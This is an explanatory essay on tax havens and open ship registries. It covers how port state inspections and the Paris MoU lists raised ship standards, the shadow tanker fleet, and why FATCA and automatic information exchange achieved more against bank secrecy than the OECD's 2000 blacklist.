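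On fertile islands such as St Kitts, settlers built sugar plantations, which were profitable enough for colonial governments to tax incomes. Plantations also brought together large numbers of Black labourers in similar conditions, who organised unions and parties that won political rights. People on poorer islands such as Cayman lived from fishing, trade and small farms. These islands had no income tax, and a white merchant elite held on to power longer through favours and vote-buying.

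Demand for offshore services rose after the Suez crisis of 1956. The crisis expanded the Eurodollar market. As Britain's African colonies moved towards independence, their white elites also looked for somewhere to hide their money. Western investors and lawyers saw Black-led governments as unstable and preferred islands with no income tax and white rulers. Merchants there chose to remain British because the connection reassured customers and protected their own position. They also let British professionals draft the laws. These islands kept their early lead because banks and law firms settle where others already have.

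The evidence for this chain is suggestive, since Hakelberg and colleagues trace it closely in only one matched pair, Cayman and St Kitts, and the two islands may differ in many ways besides their soil. But Britain ruled both, so British rule alone cannot explain Cayman's success.

Dharmapala reaches a similar conclusion from worldwide data, finding that tax havens and comparable countries have much the same history of foreign rule. That finding and the extra haven laws that followed independence from Britain count against the idea that Britain designed a network of havens. They are compatible with a smaller British role in places like Cayman, where local people wanted the business and British officials allowed it.

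Liberia had been independent for a century when Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, arrived. President Tubman was eager for the ship registry because he needed revenue to justify the deal. But private shipowners had asked for the registry before he or the US government thought of it, and a private company designed it.

### Large states that exempt themselves

The United States now offers foreigners some of the secrecy it has attacked elsewhere. Since 2010 the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) has compelled foreign banks to report on their American customers. But the United States has never joined the Common Reporting Standard, under which other governments exchange account information every year, and it sends its partners less information than it receives. A Brazilian who holds an account in Miami through a shell company can therefore avoid a report that the same account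 in the Cayman Islands would trigger. In March 2025 the US Treasury also dropped a rule that would have required domestic companies to tell it who owned them.

The European Union's tax blacklist covers only countries outside the Union, although Laffitte counts two members, Ireland and the Netherlands, as tax havens. In October 2025 the list had eleven jurisdictions, including Panama and three American territories (Guam, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands), but not the United States itself.

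The EU has other powers over its members. In 2024 its highest court upheld an order for Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, over the Irish government's objections. But that case took most of a decade and concerned only one company, whereas a blacklist applies to a whole country.

### What a sponsor was worth

Havens benefited most from a powerful ally when other large states opposed them. In 1959 the new international shipping organisation elected a safety committee, and its treaty reserved seats for the largest ship-owning nations. The older maritime powers kept Liberia and Panama off the committee, arguing that ships flying those countries' flags didn't really belong to them. The United States argued for the two countries, and in 1960 the International Court of Justice advised that excluding them had broken the treaty.

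In the following decades open registries also survived a campaign by the seafarers' unions and a proposal in the United Nations to phase them out. American support was only part of the reason. Kromah argued that closing the registries would raise freight costs for many of the developing countries considering the proposal. Nauru, by contrast, had no large state with a stake in its offshore banks, and had to cancel their licences under sanctions.

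Cayman's experience with the EU blacklist suggests that a sponsoring state can protect a haven only if it is a member of the body making the decision. The EU added Cayman in February 2020, less than three weeks after Britain left the Union. The timing doesn't prove this, because Cayman had also missed a deadline for reforms, and the EU had briefly listed Bermuda, another British territory, in 2019 while Britain was still a member.

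A large state's sponsorship did not protect a haven from that state. FATCA, a US law, applied to banks in Panama and Cayman as it did to banks in Switzerland. Panama's old understanding with the US Navy did not exempt its banks, and Britain could hardly protect Cayman from a law that British banks also had to obey.

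## How did ports raise standards on ships with lax flags?

Governments first tried to raise standards at sea by requiring every flag state to have a real connection with its ships. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), signed in 1982, lets each country set its own conditions for registration. Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but the treaty never defines the phrase.

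The phrase "genuine link" came before a court after Guinea seized the tanker Saiga in 1997 for selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast. The ship had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer and the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, according to *ITLOS Flags its Intent* (2001). When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality because the ship had no genuine link with Saint Vincent. Saint Vincent answered that a local company represented the owner and that private surveyors inspected the ship every year on Saint Vincent's behalf.

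The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected Guinea's argument in *Navire « Saiga » (No. 2)* (1999). A 1956 draft by the UN's legal experts had made a link between a ship and its flag state a condition for other states to recognise the ship's nationality. Governments dropped that condition from the 1958 treaty on the high seas and kept only the duty to have a link, and UNCLOS did the same. A country that suspects a flag state of neglecting a ship can report it to the flag state, which must then investigate. Under this ruling, the reporting country cannot treat the registration as void, so a lax flag state largely supervises itself.

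Most of the early cases before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea involved ships with modest ties to their flag state. Tullio Treves, one of its judges, found only two exceptions among the cases up to the time he wrote.

Meanwhile, a UN conference had tried to define the link. The convention it adopted in 1986 was meant to stop owners from registering ships abroad purely for financial reasons, according to IAPH's *United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships*, a summary by the world association of ports. To take effect, the convention needed 40 member states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage. The United Nations' record of the *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires* (1986) lists 15 states. Liberia joined in 2005, but this committed it to little because the treaty was not in force.

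Both efforts depended most on the consent of the countries with the least reason to give it, because a registry that tightened its conditions would lose customers to any registry that didn't.

### The power of the port

In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker owned by the American oil company Amoco, lost its steering and broke up off Brittany, spilling about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. Two weeks earlier, several European maritime authorities had signed an agreement in The Hague to inspect foreign ships, mainly to check crew conditions. After the spill, the French public and other coastal populations wanted inspectors to check safety and pollution too. Fourteen European authorities agreed to these broader inspections in January 1982, in the Paris MoU's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982).

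Under port state control, a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports and can detain them if necessary. This avoids the problem of the genuine link. A Liberian-flagged ship in Rotterdam is in Dutch territory, so Dutch officials can stop it from leaving without challenging its nationality.

Countries already had this power. But if Rotterdam detained rusty ships and Antwerp did not, the owners would unload in Antwerp. The memorandum's preamble mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. The members therefore committed to inspecting by the same rules and sharing the results. The memorandum now has 27 members, including Canada and most of coastal Europe, according to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. They suspended Russia in May 2022.

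The inspectors enforce existing treaties on safety, pollution, training and labour, and the memorandum creates no new standards. A flag state that refuses to sign a treaty does not exempt its ships from inspection under it in ports whose country has joined. Under the memorandum's "no more favourable treatment" clause, inspectors there apply the treaty's standards to every ship that calls. Ships from countries that have not joined also receive a more detailed inspection, because they lack the certificates that would normally be the first evidence of good condition.

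The clause predates the memorandum. Paris MoU (2023) guidance on air pollution traces it to Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Without the clause, "you could have flag states circumventing conventions all around the world," Dick Welsh, director of the Isle of Man's registry, told SuperyachtNews in *No more favourable treatment*.

### From inspection to ban

The Paris members carry out about 16,500 inspections a year and choose which ships to inspect by risk. Their shared database recalculates each ship's risk every day. In the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*, a tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship gets two points, and any ship over 12 years old gets one more. A flag on the blacklist adds one or two points, depending on how bad its record is. A poorly performing operator adds two. A poorly performing classification society (a private body that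 surveys and certifies ships) adds one, and so do two or more detentions in three years.

A ship that scores five points is classed as high-risk and is due for inspection every five or six months. A standard-risk ship is due every 10 to 12 months. A ship qualifies as low-risk only if it, its flag, its operator and its classification society all have good records. Inspectors may leave a low-risk ship alone for two years and don't have to inspect it until three years have passed.

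An inspector first checks the ship's certificates and walks through it, including the bridge, engine room and crew quarters. An inspector who finds evidence of a serious problem examines the ship more closely. High-risk ships, and older ships of the riskier types, get the fullest inspection from the start. If a defect is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the port detains the ship until the hazard is removed. The port sometimes lets the ship sail to a repair yard under conditions. The owner pays for the inspection that led to the detention, and the port does not release the ship until it receives payment or a guarantee.

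A ship that inspectors keep detaining can be banned from the whole region. The ban applies after more than two detentions in 36 months if the ship's flag is blacklisted, or in 24 months if it is grey-listed. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve. A third lasts at least two years, and becomes permanent if the owner cannot then meet strict conditions, which include a flag on neither list. A new flag or owner does not cancel a ban, according to the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's notice on *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025). Without that rule, owners could escape a ban by re-registering the ship, which is also how they obtain lax flags.

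These rules became stricter over time. In 2003 the members extended bans to more blacklisted ships, according to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*. A later system, described in Paris MoU's *New Inspection Regime*, applied bans to every type of ship and also to grey-listed flags.

### What a bad flag costs

Suppose a 15-year-old bulk carrier flies the Panamanian flag. Its record is clean, and its operator and classification society are well rated, so it is a low-risk ship due for inspection every 24 to 36 months. Its owner then re-registers it in the Comoros, whose flag is one of the three worst on the blacklist. The ship now has two risk points for its type, one for its age and two for its flag, which makes it high-risk. If it keeps calling at European ports, it will be due for inspection every five or six months, at least four times as often.

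The extra inspections cost money even if the ship is sound, because they take up the crew's time and may delay departure. They also bring more chances of detention. The expected yearly cost of detention is

n × d × K,

where n is the number of inspections a year, d the chance that an inspection leads to detention, and K the cost of a detention. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors detained ships in about 6% of inspections under the Panamanian flag and 23% under the Comorian flag. Let K be $75,000, which would be five lost days for a ship that earns $15,000 a day. With one inspection every two and a half years, the Panamanian ship would lose less than $2,000 a year on average. With two a year, the Comorian ship would lose about $35,000, before repairs.

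Much of that difference reflects the poor condition of other Comorian ships, and a well-kept bulk carrier would do better than 23%. Its owner would still face the extra inspections because of the other ships' records. Owners of good ships therefore have a reason to leave a registry that accepts bad ones, and a registry that wants to keep those owners has a reason to turn bad ships away. The ports gave registries an incentive to police their own customers, which the genuine link requirement had never done.

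### How the lists work

The Paris members publish white, grey and black lists of flags every year. To decide where a flag belongs, they compare its detentions over three years with a permitted rate of 7%. Let N be the number of inspections. The two limits of the grey list are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645√(N × 0.07 × 0.93)).

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the blacklist, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. The square root allows for luck, since a flag with only 40 inspections could have a bad run by chance. For Panama's 5,731 inspections, the formula gives a grey band from 369 to 433 detentions. Panama had 338, so it is on the white list.

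The figures below come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and determine the lists in force until July 2027.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White, 4th |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White, 21st |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White, 29th |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White, 36th |
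| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black, very high risk |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black, very high risk |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black, very high risk |

The three largest open registries are now much closer to Denmark than to the Comoros in their inspection records. The Cayman Islands ranked first, with no detentions in 299 inspections. So an open registry can offer low taxes and a free choice of crew while keeping its ships in good condition.

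White-list status is a modest achievement, though, because the permitted rate of 7% is well above the average, which was 4.18% in 2025. Liberia (4.7%) and Panama (5.4%) were both worse than that average. The formula also favours large registries. South Korea's rate over the three years was 4.1%, lower than Liberia's or Panama's, but it had only 219 inspections, too few to establish with enough confidence that it belonged on the white list.

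Panama returned from the grey list to the white list in July 2026. It had removed ships from its registry and improved its administration after criticism over substandard vessels and tankers that evaded sanctions, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*. Its registry advertised the new ranking to shipowners, which suggests that a large registry cares about the list even though other governments' inspectors draw it up.

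### Surveyors, insurers and unions

Many flag states have few surveyors, so they authorise classification societies to inspect and certify ships for them. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, which gives a weak society a reason to be lenient. The Paris members therefore publish a separate ranking of societies, based on detentions in which the society shared responsibility for the defect. Between 2023 and 2025, Norway-based DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, or 0.14%. A catch-all group of small societies had 35 in 342, or 10%. An owner who switches to a lenient society may get a certificate more easily, but loses any chance of low-risk status.

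This check has become less reassuring lately. The annual report describes a measurable decline in some societies' quality, though their overall rankings have hardly changed.

Insurers add to the pressure. A shipowner's liability insurance normally depends on certification by an acceptable society, and port inspectors check that ships carry the oil-pollution insurance required by treaty. Steamship Mutual's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026) recommended the lists to the shipowners it insures. A ship with a bad flag and a doubtful society may therefore find it harder to get the insurance it needs to trade with most regulated ports.

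The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which unites seafarers' and dockers' unions, has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948. Its inspectors board ships and press owners to sign agreements on pay and conditions. The ITF has the most leverage when dockers refuse to load or unload a ship until the owner signs, but this works only in ports where the unions are strong and the law permits it. The unions also supply information to the official inspection system. A seafarer's complaint can bring forward an official inspection, and when official inspectors detain a ship for breaking the labour convention, they notify the seafarers' organisations in that country.

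### Safer ships, cheap crews

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre compared standards across registries in *Flagging Standards* (2006) and found that large open registries had raised their safety and environmental standards considerably under outside pressure, but their labour standards less.

This is partly because ports had more reason to enforce safety rules than to raise sailors' pay. If France lets an unsafe tanker sail, it may have to clean oil off its own beaches, but it suffers no comparable harm if a Filipino sailor on that tanker earns less than a French sailor would. Registries also had reason to resist higher pay, because cheap crews had always been their main attraction. They could give up lax safety rules and still offer shipowners cheap crews.

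Labour inspections have grown since DeSombre wrote, because a new Maritime Labour Convention took effect in 2013. In a three-month campaign on wages and employment agreements in late 2024, the Paris members checked 3,863 ships and detained 30, or 0.78%, for defects in these areas. Most owners therefore seem to follow the convention, but they can do so and still hire crews from low-wage countries. The campaign group Human Rights at Sea argues, in *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance*, that protection for seafarers still depends heavily on unions and a few well-resourced states.

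### Did inspections make shipping safer?

Ships have become much safer since the 1980s. The insurer Allianz counted more than 200 losses of large ships a year in the early 1990s and 27 in 2024, although the world fleet had grown. Double hulls, better navigation equipment and better weather forecasts would have reduced losses even without port inspections, so inspections account for only part of this decline, and how large a part is unknown.

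Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied the effect of an inspection more directly in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008). Using about 4,000 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001, they found that ships had roughly 60% fewer deficiencies at the next inspection. Some of that fall may be chance, because inspectors pick ships that seem to be in poor condition, and a ship at its worst will tend to look better next time even if nobody intervenes. They also measured recorded deficiencies, which matter less than accidents.

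*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, which covers inspections by port authorities around the Pacific, describes a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate. Both rates could have fallen because owners bought newer ships, so the correlation does not show that inspections prevented accidents.

In the Paris region, progress has stalled. The detention rate fell from 3.87% in 2016 to 2.94% in 2020, then rose to 4.27% in 2022 and was still 4.18% in 2025. The members banned 19 ships in 2025, the most since before the pandemic. They found no single type of defect behind the increase. They read the higher rate as a possible sign of falling standards, but because they select ships by risk, it may partly mean they have become better at finding bad ships.

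The number of blacklisted flags has hardly changed in a decade either. It was 10 for 2014, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Approves New Performance Lists* (2015). It was 14 for 2018 and 10 again for 2025. The big registries improved, but small ones kept selling flags to owners the big ones no longer wanted. Some of those owners trade mostly where port inspections are rarer or less demanding. The detention rate around the Black Sea was 9.07% in 2025, roughly twice the Paris level, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

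The evidence that port controls changed the behaviour of large registries is therefore better than the evidence on how many accidents they prevented.

### Tankers that stay out of port

An inspector can detain only a ship that comes into port. Britain's rules, for example, cover foreign ships that call at a port or its anchorage to load, unload or use its services, but not ships that pass along the coast. UNCLOS gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through coastal waters, and poor maintenance alone seldom entitles a coastal state to stop them.

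This gap became important after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That December, the G7 countries and the EU barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold above a price cap. Traders responded by assembling a fleet of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and insurance from outside the main Western market. A tanker in this fleet can load at a Russian port on the Baltic, pass Denmark and unload in India without calling anywhere in the EU. Russia wants to sell the oil and the buyer wants it cheaply, so neither has much reason to detain the ship.

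These tankers barely appear in the Paris statistics. Gabon became a popular flag for them in 2024, but the Paris members inspected only two Gabonese ships in 2025 and detained neither. A flag needs at least 30 inspections in three years to appear on any list, so a registry whose ships avoid Europe cannot be blacklisted there. Oil tankers that did call at Paris ports had a detention rate of 2.68%, well below the average for all ships, probably because the owners of the worst tankers had stopped sending them.

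Some owners use forged certificates, or papers from a fraudulent website that claims to be a country's registry, instead of buying a real flag. The Paris committee discussed the growing number of such ships at its May 2026 meeting in Glasgow and decided to prepare guidance for inspectors, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026).

After the Saiga ruling, other states must respect a ship's valid registration, however weak its link to the country that registered it. But a ship flying a false flag, with no valid registration, has no nationality, and UNCLOS allows any country's warships to board it on the high seas to check its status. It is less clear what they may do next, since the right to board does not automatically include a right to confiscate the ship or prosecute the crew.

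One tanker's history shows the difficulty. In April 2025 Estonia detained the Kiwala, which claimed to be registered in Djibouti, though Djibouti denied it. Inspectors found about 40 deficiencies, and the ship left after its operators had dealt with them. In September French forces boarded the same tanker off France's Atlantic coast. It was now called the Boracay and claimed to be registered in Benin. French prosecutors charged the captain, but the ship sailed on within days.

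Governments have also put pressure on registries and individual ships. By the end of 2025 the EU had barred almost 600 named vessels from its ports and from services such as insurance. These bans apply to the ship itself, so changing its name or flag does not lift them. In November 2025 the Gambia struck dozens of tankers off its register over fraudulent certificates. A ship struck off has no nationality until it is registered under another flag, but its removal can also lead the owner to use a weaker registry or a forged one.

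Coastal states have been more cautious when a powerful country protects the ship. In May 2025 the Estonian navy tried to divert the Jaguar, a tanker without a valid flag, and Russia sent a fighter jet that entered Estonian airspace. The tanker continued to Russia. Late that year some tankers began moving to Russia's register, which gave them a flag state willing to defend them. But in January 2026 US forces seized the Marinera in the North Atlantic, even though the tanker had switched to the Russian flag during the chase.

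## Why did the attack on bank secrecy achieve more than the first OECD blacklist?

Port inspectors can detain a ship when it comes into port, but a hidden bank account can stay in the haven, where the owner's home tax office has no powers. Rich states therefore had to make the haven's government or its banks hand over the information. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, threatened havens with sanctions from 1998 but had largely retreated by 2002. A second campaign, which began during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, led more than 100 jurisdictions to report foreigners' accounts to the owners' home tax offices every year.

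### The list of June 2000

In 1996 the leaders of the G7, seven large rich economies, asked the OECD for ways to counter harmful tax competition. The OECD's 1998 report defined tax havens by low or zero taxes, bank secrecy, a failure to exchange tax information and a lack of real activity behind the income booked there. Luxembourg and Switzerland, OECD members that sold bank secrecy themselves, did not approve it.

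According to Sullivan's *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens* (2007), OECD officials then examined 47 jurisdictions. They cleared six, and another six, including the Cayman Islands and Bermuda, stayed off the list by promising reforms in advance. The OECD named the other 35 in June 2000 and gave them until 31 July 2001 to commit to reform. If they refused, OECD members might impose taxes on payments sent there, disallow tax deductions for business done there, or end tax treaties with them.

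Twenty-five of the 35 havens were current or former British colonies, and a meeting of Commonwealth finance ministers that September helped them to organise a joint reply. Kudrle's *The OECD's Harmful Tax Competition Initiative and the Tax Havens* describes their complaint that the OECD was imposing a new form of colonial control by holding them to standards they had no part in setting. The havens also objected that the OECD had spared its own members.

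In Washington, a new group called the Center for Freedom and Prosperity lobbied conservatives in Congress on the havens' behalf. The Congressional Black Caucus warned that the OECD's campaign threatened fragile economies nearby. On 10 May 2001, the US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, announced that the United States would not support an attack on low taxes as such. He still wanted havens to answer requests for information about suspected tax evaders.

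The July deadline passed without sanctions. The OECD stopped demanding real activity and asked only for information on request. Many havens accepted even this only on a condition that became known as the Isle of Man clause. They would not have to reform until every listed haven and every OECD member, including Luxembourg and Switzerland, had made the same commitment. In 2003 the condition expanded to cover competitors such as Hong Kong and Singapore. A haven could therefore get off the list by making a promise it might never have to keep.

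By 2007 only Andorra, Liberia, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands and Monaco had neither made a commitment nor persuaded the OECD to drop them from its list. But the 30 OECD members needed 990 bilateral agreements to exchange information with all 33 cooperating havens, and they had signed about 15.

The first blacklist campaign had no visible effect on the money held in haven banks. Kudrle tested whether the growth of haven banks' liabilities departed from its earlier pattern and found no significant change, either across the havens or in Cayman alone. Deposits in Cayman from customers other than banks tripled between 1998 and 2006, to about $610 billion.

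### Three explanations for the retreat

Sullivan bases much of his account on *Havens in a Storm* (2006), in which the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that the havens won a debate about legitimacy. The OECD usually works through persuasion and peer pressure, so it is vulnerable to charges of hypocrisy. Sharman also gives the Center for Freedom and Prosperity a pivotal role in changing the Bush administration's mind.

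Kudrle finds from the OECD's reports that much of the retreat took place before anyone knew who had won the US election of November 2000, so a group that lobbied the new administration in 2001 can't have caused that part of it. This doesn't undermine Sharman's wider argument, because the havens had begun their protests in the summer of 2000.

*The Hypocritical Hegemon* (Hakelberg, 2020) attributes the difference to business interests. According to its chapter *Countering Harmful Tax Practices*, the OECD made a mistake by combining tax evasion by individuals and tax avoidance by multinationals in one project. Large companies had little reason to defend individuals' secret accounts, but they would have lost money if governments had attacked low-tax subsidiaries. Business associations in the United States and elsewhere therefore opposed the project. The Clinton administration never credibly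 threatened economic sanctions against jurisdictions that refused to cooperate, and it accepted a much weaker version of the project before it left office. At home, it generally failed to pass rules against tax avoidance but succeeded with rules against evasion.

Hakelberg's explanation accounts for what the OECD gave up better than the charge of unfairness does. That charge applied to the whole campaign, yet the OECD dropped the part aimed at companies and kept the demand for information about individuals. The charge does explain the Isle of Man clause, which made each haven's duties depend on Switzerland's. *Tax Havens* (Eden and Kudrle, 2005) points out that the OECD's members also had conflicting interests, because they wanted to protect their tax revenue but keep their own companies competitive abroad.

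### Twelve treaties each

The financial crisis left governments with large deficits and made tax evasion a political priority. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, declared that the era of bank secrecy was over and threatened sanctions against havens that did not sign at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The OECD named 42 havens that fell short. Within five days, all of them had promised to comply, and havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

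The treaties still provided information only on request. A tax office had to name the taxpayer and give good grounds for suspicion, which is hard to do when the account is secret. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, though one Swiss bank alone had admitted to over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Twelve treaties per haven also left most of the world uncovered. A full network between 52 havens and some 220 countries and territories would have needed about 11,000 treaties. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. These counted towards the 12 but did not help anyone collect tax.

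*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) measured how depositors responded to the treaties. It used confidential quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from the world's banks. The figures covered deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011 and showed, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland. The paper compared how deposits changed after a country and a haven made a treaty with how they changed over the same period between countries and havens that had no treaty.

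A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some of the original deposits belonged to companies with nothing to hide. If evaders owned about half of the original deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the treaty cut evaders' deposits by about 22%.

Most of this money seems to have moved to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. When France signed a treaty with one haven, French deposits rose by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with France, and did not rise in those that had one. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

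After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information in August 2009, for example, a wealth manager was secretly recorded advising one of France's richest people to move $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. The money went back to France only after the recordings became public.

The size of these movements is less certain than their direction. The figures leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three quarters of foreigners' wealth in Swiss banks. They also count a French resident's account as Panamanian if a Panamanian shell company owns it on paper. But the pattern was clear enough to show that the G20's rule rewarded havens for signing as few useful treaties as possible.

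### If four of five havens sign

An example shows why the last haven matters. Suppose a country's residents hide $100 billion equally among five havens, and four of them agree to report the money they hold. The owners of that $80 billion must choose between declaring it and moving it to the fifth haven. Declaring it costs them 20% of the account in back taxes, penalties and future tax. If moving it costs everyone 5%, all $80 billion moves.

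In practice the cost of moving will vary. One owner may already have an account in the fifth haven, while another may speak no language used there and distrust its banks. Let T be the cost of declaring, and let the cost of moving be spread evenly across the $80 billion, from zero up to a maximum of M. Owners move if it costs them less than T. The amount declared, in billions of dollars, is then

80 × (1 − T/M)

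as long as M is at least as large as T. If M is smaller, everyone moves.

| Highest cost of moving (M) | Moves to the fifth haven | Declared when four havens sign | Declared when all five sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | $80bn | $0 | $100bn |
| 25% | $64bn | $16bn | $100bn |
| 50% | $32bn | $48bn | $100bn |
| 100% | $16bn | $64bn | $100bn |

The last column assumes that banks report every account and that owners have no other haven to move their money to. If owners can move their money easily, the first four signatures achieve nothing and the fifth brings in the whole $100 billion. The fifth haven also has the strongest reason to refuse, because its deposits would grow from $20 billion to $100 billion if it stayed out.

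Even without the fifth haven's consent, the home government can get owners to declare more money by making it cheaper to declare. If an amnesty halves T to 10% and M is 25%, owners declare $48 billion instead of $16 billion. The government can also try to make moving more expensive. Total haven deposits stayed stable after 2009, which suggests that moving was cheap for many evaders. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that governments should seek one agreement covering all havens at once instead of signing treaties one by one.

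### A penalty on banks

The United States had meanwhile found a way to pressure the banks themselves. A whistleblower told American prosecutors that UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, had served tens of thousands of American taxpayers. In February 2009 UBS paid $780 million to settle a criminal case over helping clients evade tax.

UBS could not easily ignore the prosecutors because, as the international relations blog Duck of Minerva explains, a bank can hardly do international business without dealing in dollars. Emmenegger argues in *The long arm of justice* (2015) that this dependence lets American authorities force foreign banks to settle or plead guilty. The pressure also reached the Swiss government. Emmenegger writes in *Swiss banking secrecy and the problem of international cooperation in tax matters* (2017) that Switzerland depended on the health of its largest banks, so threatening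 to indict them also threatened the country.

Even a bank without an American office was vulnerable to American prosecutors. In 2012 they indicted Wegelin, a Swiss bank founded in 1741, and froze its correspondent account, the account at another bank through which it made dollar payments. Wegelin closed within a year, according to the political science site Good Authority. The United States can still do this. *‘Kiss of death’* (Ruehl and Aliaj, 2026) describes how American action put MBaer, a Zurich bank, out of business after it had survived years of scrutiny by the Swiss.

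Prosecutors could pursue only banks they had evidence against. In 2010 Congress passed a general rule, FATCA, which requires foreign banks to report on their American customers. If a bank does not comply, anyone paying it interest, dividends or certain other income from the United States must withhold 30% for the US Treasury. This applies even to income the bank collects for non-American customers.

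Suppose a bank in a haven receives $40 million a year from American shares and bonds, and earns $1 million a year in fees from Americans who want secrecy. If it refuses to report those Americans, the bank and its other customers lose $12 million a year so that the bank can keep $1 million in fees. It will either report the Americans or close their accounts.

The penalty is the same whether or not the bank's government has signed anything, so an American evader who moves to the fifth haven in the earlier example gains nothing if the banks there also invest in the United States. FATCA raised M because the evader would need a bank with hardly any American business, and such a bank would be less useful and perhaps less safe.

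Secrecy laws still forbade many banks to report. These banks stood to lose money by obeying their own country's law, so they had a reason to ask their governments to change it. Almost all financial institutions have agreed to report, and the United States received the first batch of information in 2015. By 2022, FATCA agreements covered 113 countries, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026).

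The sanctions threatened in 2000 would have required many governments to act together, and some of the cost would have fallen on their own companies. FATCA required only one legislature to act, and foreign banks bore much of the cost. It also targeted individuals who hid money, not multinationals' low-tax subsidiaries, so American multinationals had little reason to fight it.

FATCA was at least as open to a charge of hypocrisy as the OECD's list. Havens had no say in writing it, and the United States did not require its own banks to report as much about foreigners. It succeeded anyway, which suggests that the havens' arguments prevailed in 2001 largely because nobody backed the OECD's list with a credible threat. But the financial crisis had also made voters and governments much less tolerant of tax evasion by the time of FATCA, so the threat may not explain the whole difference.

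### From American accounts to everyone's

FATCA mainly helped the United States collect tax, although some partner countries received limited data on their own residents' American accounts in return. In September 2013 the G20 adopted automatic exchange as a standard for other countries, and in 2014 the OECD wrote the detailed rules, known as the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). The first countries exchanged information in 2017, and most others, including Switzerland, followed in 2018.

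Under the CRS, a bank in Singapore must find out where its foreign customers live for tax purposes. It sends the Singaporean tax authority the balance of each French resident's account, along with the year's interest, dividends and proceeds from sales of investments. Singapore forwards this to the French tax office, which doesn't have to suspect anyone first and can compare the report with the customer's tax return.

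If the account belongs to a company, the bank must classify the company as "passive" or "active". A passive company mainly holds money or investments, and the bank must identify and report the people behind it. An active company gets less than half its income from investments and holds less than half its assets to produce such income. The bank does not have to look for an active company's owners.

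Havens cooperated because of American pressure, even though they expected foreign capital to leave and their economies to suffer, according to *The redistributive impact of hypocrisy in international taxation* (Hakelberg and Schaub, 2018). FATCA probably also made it harder for them to refuse other countries. Banks that had built systems to find American customers could adapt them to find French ones, and governments that had lifted bank secrecy for the United States had a weaker excuse for refusing France.

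Under the system, governments exchanged information on 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to figures that the trade site RegFollower reported from a December 2025 meeting in New Delhi.

### How much hidden money came into view

*Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital* (Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues, 2026) notes that several studies have found sizeable falls in haven deposits since governments began to exchange information automatically. But deposits can fall because owners brought their money home or because they hid it elsewhere, as many did after 2009. Researchers need to track the owners to tell which happened.

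*Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) matched about 650,000 reports a year from foreign banks to Danish residents' tax, wealth and bank-transfer records. To measure how much money came home, it compared transfers from haven accounts that the recipients owned with payments from other people's haven accounts, such as wages or fees. Automatic exchange gave nobody a reason to increase those payments.

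The two types of transfer followed the same trend from 2005 to 2012 but diverged in 2013, when the G20 endorsed the new standard. Transfers from people's own accounts eventually rose by 150% relative to the others. Each krone that people brought back raised their recorded wealth in Denmark by about one krone, which suggests that the tax office had not known about the money. Transfers from countries that are not havens did not diverge in this way.

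Boas and colleagues estimate that Danes brought home 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden abroad, and began to declare another 20% that they left there. A further 10% remained undeclared, but the tax office could now find it by auditing people whose tax returns did not match their banks' reports. Together these changes reduced the offshore tax gap by about 70%. Collecting tax on the last 10% would require those audits, so changes in behaviour alone reduced evasion by closer to 60%.

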